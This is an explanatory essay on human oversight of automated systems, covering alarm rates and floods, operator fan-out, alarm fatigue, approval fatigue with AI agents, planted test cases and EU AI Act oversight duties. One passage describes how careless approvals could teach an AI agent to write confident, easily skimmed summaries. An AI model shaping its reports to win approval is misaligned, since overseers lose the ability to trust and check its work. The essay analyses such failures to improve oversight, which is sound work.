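Process plants usually compare their alarm rates with ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide first published by an equipment users' association in 1999. The guide's fourth edition adds material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) tabulates the benchmarks. The target for each operator console is about one alarm every ten minutes. About two in that time is "sub-optimal", and anything above that is poor.

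The plant's 251 alarms a day come to 1.7 every ten minutes, which is above the target but not yet poor. In *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, Hollifield considers about 150 a day acceptable and about 300 the most an operator can manage. A sample report in Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* sets a higher threshold for action, at 432 a day. The plant would reach 432 a day with 3,440 pumps, and by then a third of its alarms would already wait more than half an hour.

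The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading recover. If operators dealt with alarms one at a time, even the target rate would fill their whole shift, and the plant's 251 alarms a day would take 42 hours. The target is workable because an operator can start on the next alarm while the process responds to the last action. Some alarms also take longer to deal with than others. When a pump has stopped, the operator restarts it or starts the spare. But when the level is too high in a tank with three inlets and three outlets, the operator may have to compare six flows, and Hollifield thinks an hour might be enough for only a few such alarms.

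An average can hide an alarm flood, which starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. If alarms at the hypothetical plant were random, a ten-minute period with more than ten of them would occur about once in eight years. Floods are common in real plants because one event can trigger many alarms. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, within the target, although 252 of the week's alarms arrived in two floods totaling 70 minutes. The operators probably missed 182 of those 252, based on a simple count of the alarms beyond ten in each ten-minute period.

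Alarm floods tend to come when operators most need the alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery as the key incident. Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can supervise:

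FO = AT/IT

AT is the average time between occasions when a machine needs attention, and IT is the average time an operator spends on each one. A pump at the plant raises an alarm about once every eight days, or every 11,460 minutes, and the operator spends three minutes on it. Fan-out is AT divided by IT, which here is 11,460/3, or 3,820 pumps. At that number the operator's utilisation reaches 100%. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and if a plant staffed to it, the queue of alarms would keep growing.

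*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second version of the formula, which starts from neglect time, or how long a robot can go unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. The paper cites earlier findings that one person can command 8 to 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance levelled off at about 8 robots in the original experiments by Olsen and Wood, but it found no such plateau for some other tasks.

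Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) estimated in *FleetScape* that a pilot supervising building-inspection drones would have to attend to each one every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds. That gives a fan-out, the number of drones one pilot can handle, of 10.6. Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. The researchers paused the simulation to ask the pilots about the drones' status, and the average score fell from 0.86 out of 1 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. The pilots rated their own workload at 4.2 on a ten-point scale with five drones, 5.8 with ten and 6.3 with fifteen.

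Most of the loss of awareness came before the fleet reached its calculated limit. Five drones would take up about 47% of a pilot's time and ten about 94%, and most of the professional pilots considered five realistic for actual flights. Each drone covered fewer inspection points in the largest fleet (32) than in the smallest (40). The pilots may not be to blame for that, since the fifteen drones in the largest fleet covered about 480 of the 532 points and had few left to inspect.

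Fan-out relies on averages, so it is unreliable when several machines need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 31% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages do not limit the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting time. *Introducing ROADS* found that people could handle several vehicle requests at once, within limits, but its participants were alert and rested.

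Suppose a network switch at the plant fails and 200 pumps appear faulty in the same minute. At three minutes each, the alarms take ten hours to handle. Because ordinary alarms keep arriving, the operator needs about 21 hours to clear the backlog, and the alarm from a pump that really is failing could be anywhere in it. Waymo's agents faced a similar surge during the San Francisco power cut.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, shows how far peak demand for remote operators can exceed average demand. If every vehicle in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help once in 397 hours, about 19,000 operators working in shifts could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on Boston's roads at any given moment. If an emergency meant that each of them needed a remote driver, Boston alone would need almost eight times those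 19,000 operators.

A company can employ enough operators for the busiest moment, or it can employ fewer and accept a small chance that none is free when a device needs help. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) calculates how many operators each option requires for self-driving cars that merge onto highways. If the company employs fewer, its devices need a safe way to wait for an operator.

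### Alarm fatigue

Staff with alarm fatigue respond to alarms more slowly or less often after long exposure to them. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. Research cited in *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care* found that between 85% and 99% of intensive care alarms are false or clinically insignificant. The Joint Commission, a US hospital accreditor, received reports of 98 alarm-related injuries to patients, including 80 deaths, between January 2009 and June 2012, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*.

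However, nurses respond faster to the alarms that matter most. Researchers filmed 38 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, where monitors sounded 11,745 alarms. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that almost all the alarms were valid but only 50 were critical. The median response time was 10.4 minutes overall, but nurses reached the critical alarms in about a minute on average. They could evidently tell which alarms mattered, perhaps because they knew the child. An operator with 2,000 pumps knows much less about each one.

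The number of alarms may matter less than how many of them are false. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. The two busier hospitals had 17 or 18 alarms an hour for each nurse, or about three every ten minutes, which would be poor by the industrial benchmarks. Staff still confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added only one second. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and every five extra alarms an hour added about a second.

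Staff can confirm an alarm without helping the patient, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were real. They also compared busier hours with quieter ones, which would not reveal whether staff had got into the habit of taking alarms less seriously over the years. Staff described this habit in interviews, and one nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf".

Psychology experiments support the nurse's comparison. People quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond more slowly when many are false, according to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites a study in which fatigue increased as the share of false alarms rose from 30% to 70%, which is still below the 95.5% at the hypothetical plant.

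Only about 4.5% of alarms signal a real fault, so an operator who expects the next one to be false will nearly always be right. Ignoring it would still be a mistake, because missing a fault costs 10,000. Ignoring an alarm therefore costs about 450 on average, while a review costs 20. But the operator does the review, and the company pays for a missed fault. Operators can also receive more alarms than they can handle. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey of computer security teams by Vectra AI, a company that sells threat detection, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

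### Long watches

Attention also declines when little happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, after Britain's air force asked why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They caught about 84% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 73% after that. The nurses in Philadelphia also responded more slowly towards the end of the working day, but they were busy, so tiredness may explain their slower responses better than boredom.

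People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers who searched artificial baggage images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). About four of the 84 alarms the pump operator sees in a shift are real, which is closer to the one-in-a-hundred condition.

Reducing false alarms means that more of the alarms are real, but it also leaves the operator with less to do. If engineers cut the plant's false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05%, the operator would get 35 alarms a day, a third of them real, and utilisation would fall to about 7%. The alarm system would be much better, but nobody can watch a quiet screen attentively for the other 93% of a shift. The plant should give the operator other work and rely on the alarm to interrupt it.

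### The ironies of automation

The loss of skill that Bainbridge described in 1983 is one of her "ironies of automation". Another is that designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest, so operators of automated plants may need more training than their predecessors did.

Someone who has not been controlling a process loses track of its current state and loses the skill to run it, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. To take over while the situation gets worse, that person has to notice the relevant readings, understand them and predict what will happen next. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft,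 and all 228 people on board died.

At the plant, how much skill the operator loses depends on which work the machine takes over. A detector with fewer false alarms still leaves the operator about four real faults a shift to practise on. If the controller stops pumps with obvious faults by itself, the operator handles only the obscure faults, without ever having practised on the easy ones.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make both problems worse. An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. Its user has to pursue a goal and check the agent's work at the same time, and approving its steps soon becomes routine. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer", because the user gets less practice at the underlying task and so becomes less able to recognise a bad step.

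Their evidence includes software developers' own reports, studies of critical thinking among people who use AI, and early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with it. None of it shows how quickly operators of physical equipment lose their skills, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. Their reply applies even more strongly to a device that can act physically, for example by closing a valve.

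They also describe how poor oversight could make the system itself worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired person's approvals teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. A tired operator's wrong labels could make a pump detector less accurate in much the same way.

### Owners who approve their own devices

In a smart home, the overseer is usually the owner, who has no training, no set hours and no one to take over. An AI assistant might ask for permission to turn down the heating, start the dishwasher or unlock the door for a courier. Mitchell and colleagues report that users who repeatedly approve requests from AI agents develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Their examples come mainly from software work, but a homeowner has even less reason to study each request.

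If the assistant asks for approval 15 times a day and one request in 1,000 is a mistake, the owner will approve about 1,000 harmless requests, over more than two months, for each one that should be refused. If the prompt to unlock a door looks the same as the prompt to dim a lamp, the owner will probably tap "yes" on both.

Attackers already exploit this habit. In 2022, someone with an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one.

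The owner both checks the request and benefits from approving it, because they want the task done. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating those roles, which a company can do but a household usually can't. Their advice to reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement is more useful at home. An owner could let the assistant control the lights and keep the heating between 17 and 22°C without asking, and be asked to approve only requests that involve locks, ovens or alarms. The owner might read these requests if they came only once a week.

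### Fixing and grouping alarms

The best place to start is the alarms themselves. Hollifield reports that 60% to 80% of all alarms on a typical system come from 10 to 30 sources, which engineers can find by ranking sources by alarm count. Many are chattering alarms, which turn on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around its limit. Chattering alarms accounted for 52% of all alarms across 15 improvement projects at power plants.

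When a reading wavers around an alarm's limit, the alarm can start and clear repeatedly. A simple remedy is to clear the alarm at a lower level than the one that starts it. For example, if a pump's vibration alarm starts at 7 mm/s and clears only below 6 mm/s, a reading that wavers between 6.8 and 7.1 mm/s raises one alarm instead of dozens. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated chemical plant, uses alarms of this kind.

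Engineers can also delay alarms. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have held back every alarm for a baby whose problem persisted. The same delay would do little harm if the alarm were for a worn bearing.

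Grouping related alarms is the main defence against alarm floods. If the software recognises that 200 pumps share a failed network switch, it can raise one alarm that takes three minutes to handle instead of 200 that take ten hours. It should also list the pumps and raise a new alarm for any that still look faulty once the network is back. Otherwise the grouped alarm could hide a real fault.

Hollifield says that a full review typically removes 50% to 75% of the alarms configured on a system. He works for a company that carries out such reviews, and the figures don't measure whether operators catch more faults. Removing alarms that need no response almost certainly helps, though, because they only take up operators' time. Training operators to handle a bad alarm system achieves less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that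 received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses were given a manual on managing alarms.

### AI that filters alerts first

A second AI model can review the alarms before the operator does. Suppose it removes 80% of the plant's false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones. The table compares this with repairing the worst alarm sources, assuming that removes 60% of the false alarms and no real ones.

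| Arrangement | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Utilisation | Real alarms lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 251 | 4.5% | 52% | None |
| Worst sources repaired | 107 | 11% | 22% | None |
| AI filter | 59 | 18% | 12% | 4 a week |

The detector already misses about four faults a week, and the filter would roughly double the number that never reach a person. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on the operator. With a perfect reviewer, it saves about 3,850 a day in reviews but loses 5,700 in missed faults. The reviewer who errs 10% of the time would have missed some of those faults anyway. That reviewer would also have stopped 19 healthy pumps a day, at a cost of 500 each, in response to false alarms that the filter removes, so the filter saves about 8,300 a day overall. A filter is most useful where human review is weakest, so the plant needs to measure its operators' error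 rates before buying one.

### Routing by current load

Software can also change what it sends according to how busy the operator is. Conklin and colleagues propose this for a submarine's cybersecurity alerts. When the crew is busy, only the more important alerts would reach the operator, and the AI would handle the rest. But a crew may be busiest when an intrusion would do the most damage, so the design estimates exposure to attack separately and sends more alerts when exposure is high. It also logs every alert it hides and requires the operator to review a sample. Conklin and colleagues present their central idea, that the surroundings predict how well people review, as a hypothesis for others to test.

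In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses who wore a smartwatch that helped them prioritise alarms reached the ones that needed action in a median of 3.3 minutes, compared with 8.1 without it. They spent about as much time with patients as before. But they still reached alarms that needed no action sooner than those that did, in 1.6 minutes, so the watch made them faster without putting the important alarms first. *FleetAgent* (2026) applies the same idea to driverless fleets by trying to identify which vehicles are likely to need an operator's attention.

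### Manual practice and planted test cases

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate staff and enforce breaks. The case for manual practice rests more on what is known about skill loss than on trials in control rooms, but the added workload is easy to estimate. If the plant's operators diagnosed one alarm in ten from the raw readings, and each took five extra minutes, utilisation would rise from 52% to 61%. The operators would have time for this at 2,000 pumps but not at 3,440, where it would push utilisation past 100%, and practice is one of the first things an overloaded plant gives up.

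Hidden test cases, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, show whether an operator is still paying attention. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. If the plant added six simulated faults a day to the alarm queue, they would take 18 minutes of operator time a day and raise the share of alarms that deserve a response from 4.5% to 6.8%. After a month, the plant would have 180 results. If operators caught 90% of them, the plant could estimate the true detection rate to within about four percentage points, which it cannot do from real faults that nobody noticed.

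Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed test to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. If managers instead discipline operators for missed tests, operators will focus on spotting the tests. Simulated faults must also look like real ones, or the tests will measure only how well operators recognise simulations. An operator who suspects a test may be slow to stop a pump that really is failing, so the software should reveal each test as soon as the operator has responded.

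## Trust, responsibility and legal duties

Even if all five premises are true, adding a person may not make the system deserve more reliance, because the person may spoil more outputs than they correct. The argument therefore also needs the h/f condition from the experiments.

The argument has another gap, because it compares a machine under review with the same machine left alone, whereas a company may choose a different machine because it has a reviewer. Suppose a plant's conventional controller takes a wrong action 0.5% of the time and a new AI controller does so 2% of the time. No manager would let the AI run by itself. An operator who blocks half of its wrong actions and none of its right ones lowers the rate to 1%, which reassures the manager enough to replace the old controller. The plant now makes twice as many mistakes as before, even though the operator satisfies all five premises.

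### Trust and trustworthiness can move separately

Giving people a role in a system can increase their trust in it without improving the system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to make forecasts and let them choose whether to use an imperfect algorithm. People who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts chose it more often, were happier with the process and were more likely to think the algorithm superior. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. A supplier could presumably increase trust in a bad cooling controller in the same way, by letting users change the temperature by half a degree.

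A system can also improve without gaining people's trust. When an engineer tests the shut-off valve on a water tank and corrects the level at which the backup takes over, the tank becomes safer, but the people who drink the water never hear about it. Trust can even fall while a system improves. If a plant starts publishing every correction its operators make, its customers learn of errors that nobody used to mention.

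Lee and See (2004), in a widely used review of trust in automation, call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails, while those who trust it too little leave a good one unused. Trust can match a machine's average accuracy and still be too high in some conditions. Suppose a fault detector is right 95% of the time in dry weather, which prevails on two days in three, and 50% of the time in the rain, making it right 80% of the time overall. An operator who gives it 80% trust every day will still follow it in the rain, when it is no better than chance.

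Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) showed that people can trust a physical device far more than its performance warrants. A robot guided 26 participants to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. When the researchers then staged a fire, with smoke and an alarm, all 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) measured trust and performance separately, using an aid similar to the one that misled pilots about ice in the earlier experiment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches while a neural network advised them on icing. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, and the other half also saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group estimated the network's accuracy better, which was the measure of trust. They also stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a first response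 that was not working. Because the display improved both trust and performance, the study cannot show that better-calibrated trust prevented the stalls.

Calibrating people's trust in an AI does not always improve their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Participants who saw the AI's confidence relied on it more when that confidence was high and less when it was low, yet their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that calibrated trust can improve decisions only when people have knowledge that the AI lacks. Even a plant that measures its operators' trust in a detector well therefore still has to count the faults they catch to learn whether their decisions are better.

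### A person who answers for the machine

Supporters of human oversight also argue that, whether or not it improves decisions, somebody should have to explain any harm a machine does, put it right and bear the consequences. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because neither the maker nor the operator can predict their behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it. Requiring an operator to approve each action seems to close this gap.

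Some evidence suggests that accountability also improves the work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid, and told some of them that they would have to justify their results. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This gives a practical as well as a moral reason to hold people accountable, at least when they have the means to check the aid.

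The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named the best-known objection the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame and so protects the system, even if that person had little control over what it did.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. This and a misleading reading of the water level led them to cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Many accounts blamed the operators, although investigators had also criticised their training and the design of the control room. A dashboard for connected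 devices can mislead its users in the same way if it displays the command sent to an actuator as if it were the actuator's position.

Legal duties can make the crumple zone worse. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the developer's instructions. Suppose a supplier instructs operators to check every alarm against the raw readings, which takes ten minutes per alarm. The operator at the hypothetical plant gets about 84 alarms in an eight-hour shift, so following the instruction would take 14 hours. The operator will therefore break the instruction every day, and after an accident the supplier can use the manual to show that the operator didn't follow it.

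The objection shows that an employer who holds people accountable for a machine without giving them control over it makes them scapegoats, not that nobody should be accountable. The remote agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin had some control, but other people wrote the prompt, which combined two questions, and they should be accountable for that.

### Green's case against oversight policies

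Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and finds two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the overseeing that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because agencies and vendors can point to the person in charge without fixing the algorithm's defects.

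Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

There are good counterarguments to the first flaw. Some reviewers do improve on the machine, as the Siemens workers with heatmaps did, and Green's evidence comes mostly from judgements about people, such as who is likely to reoffend. Inspection can show whether a pump has a worn bearing, so its operators can learn from their mistakes sooner than a judge can. But this also strengthens Green's proposal, because a plant that can easily test whether its reviewers catch faults should do so rather than assume they do.

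Another reply is that removing the person would leave those affected with no one to appeal to. Keeping a complaints office with the power to correct decisions would meet that need better than having a technician approve 288 cooling decisions a day.

### Conditions for control to be meaningful

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned it into two conditions for any autonomous system, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it and to the relevant facts around it. A pump controller that shuts off a hospital's water to protect a bearing fails this condition. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

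Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An operator who presses "approve" without understanding the controller does not satisfy tracing, but an engineer who understands it and sets the pump's limits can. This is the best answer to Elish's concern because it places responsibility on the person who had the knowledge and control, and that person may work for the supplier.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) instead set conditions for an effective overseer, who needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Power and access to the facts roughly match the first three premises, and Gaube and colleagues add time. The five premises cover the operator's ability to catch the error but leave out the last condition, the motivation to do so.

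Employers often weaken that motivation without meaning to. If an operator stops a healthy pump, the loss of 500 appears in the day's figures under their name, whereas a pump whose real alarm they dismissed may fail a week later on someone else's shift. Operators therefore have a personal reason to let doubtful pumps run, even when stopping them would be expected to cost the plant less. A plant can correct this by judging operators on whether a stop was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

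### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The EU AI Act imposes human oversight duties only for high-risk AI systems. It divides them between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it in their work.

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

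- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The deployer supplies the people who oversee the system, and under the European Commission's *Article 26* they need "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must inform workers before using such a system at their workplace.

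These duties cover the early premises better than the later ones. The powers to override and stop let the person intervene while the outcome can still change, and the duties on understanding and interpretation help the person judge. Neither article sets a response time or a maximum caseload, so an operator with too many alarms has to rely on the words "effectively" and "support". The duty on automation bias is also weak. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, many students who had been warned that the diagnostic aid was imperfect still followed it when it was wrong.

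The most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition cameras. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. The second check catches no extra errors if both people make the same mistakes, which is a risk because they will usually be looking at the same blurred image.

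Breaches of either duty can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so McClune (2026) goes too far in *AI's human in the loop means you* by complaining that nobody says how to enforce this oversight. McClune's other complaint, that nobody says exactly how to provide it, is fair. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance, but those measures don't have to include how often the overseer is wrong.

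### Which connected devices count as high-risk

A connected device can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is if its AI is used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The second is if its AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. A safety component is one that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property.

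Most smart-home devices are not high-risk under that test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contrast two heating products. Software that improves combustion in a gas boiler may be a safety component, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

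The high-risk category is harder to apply to infrastructure. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, an AI pressure sensor for drinking water is high-risk, while a tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline is not, because separate safety systems keep working. A system that monitors an electricity grid for anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check.

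The draft also exempts a grid system that warns operators of a coming outage, on the grounds that a wrong warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed outages. Operators who have come to rely on the warnings may not look for an outage that the system failed to predict. The exemption removes the oversight duties from a device whose whole benefit depends on a person. The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, before legislators changed the definition of a safety component, and the draft's examples do not bind courts.

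Under the EU's AI Act, AI in medical devices is high-risk roughly from Class IIa upwards, according to a specialist quoted by RAPS, a professional body for healthcare regulation. Class IIa is the second-lowest of the main risk classes for medical devices. One example of high-risk AI is software that regulates the dose in an infusion pump. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as another.

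The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Motor vehicles were already on that list, so Article 14 does not directly govern a robotaxi. For machinery, the Commission must add safety requirements to the machinery rules that reflect Article 14, but they need not reflect Article 26. A manufacturer of an AI-controlled press will therefore have to make oversight possible, while the factory's duty to staff it will depend on other law, such as general rules on safety at work.

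### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Both were due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed them without changing their wording.

| Connected device | Position in the AI Act | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in water or electricity supply | Critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
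| AI that controls an infusion pump's dose | Medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in a factory machine | Machinery, under its own rules | Matching design requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| AI that only schedules home heating | Not high-risk | No such duties |

Many devices will stay outside the rules for longer. The European Union exempted high-risk systems placed on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one AI pressure sensor in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. For equipment that a plant keeps for twenty years, this exemption may matter more than the postponement.

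Providers and deployers do have one related duty now: they must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although since July they have not had to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus's changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little evidence could make the same complaint about the delay.

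### Rules on remote assistance in the United States

US rules on remote staff for driverless vehicles have developed state by state. California's 2018 regulations for driverless testing required a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator, and a training programme for those operators. A 2024 California law, in effect since July 2026, requires companies to keep an emergency telephone line and to fit their cars with a device that lets emergency crews speak to a remote operator. When officials tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct the cars away.

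Senator Edward Markey's office announced in March 2026 that he was preparing a federal bill on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report. He also urged NHTSA to investigate the industry. His office had found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with staff overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of remote staff had no US driving licence.

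A licence requirement would be easy to enforce, and knowing local road rules must help an agent who is asked about a school bus. But the requirement would show only that agents are qualified. The reporting rules could provide more information if they covered how often agents answer wrongly as well as how often they answer. If a company's agents step in often, its cars may be overcautious or dangerous, and a count of interventions does not distinguish between the two.

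### Standards and proof that oversight works

Under the AI Act, companies that follow a harmonised standard, meaning one published in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines for the high-risk system standards in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development, including the one on logging, transparency and human oversight, so providers do not yet have an agreed test for Article 14.

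The existing rules ask for much more evidence that a person is present and equipped than that the person makes a difference.

| Rule | Evidence of a person with the means to act | Evidence that oversight works |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Interface, override and stop control | The word "effectively", with no set measure |
| Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | Logs and monitoring, but no duty to calculate the overseer's errors |
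| California's 2024 law | Emergency line and voice link to an operator | A two-minute limit for redirecting the fleet |
| Senator Markey's planned bill | Location, qualifications and delay | Possibly its reporting rules, depending on what they cover |

The CISA guidance contains no measurements, and TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo compared the programme with industry guidance, so neither supplies the missing evidence.

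A better model for a human oversight standard is IEC 61511, the process safety standard, which grades protective systems by how often they fail when needed. Operators could be graded the same way. If they catch 29 planted faults in a row, this shows with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. At six tests a day, that takes five days. Showing that they miss fewer than one in a hundred would take 299 catches in a row, or about fifty days. The plant would also have to count how often operators stop healthy pumps, because an operator who stopped every pump would pass both tests.
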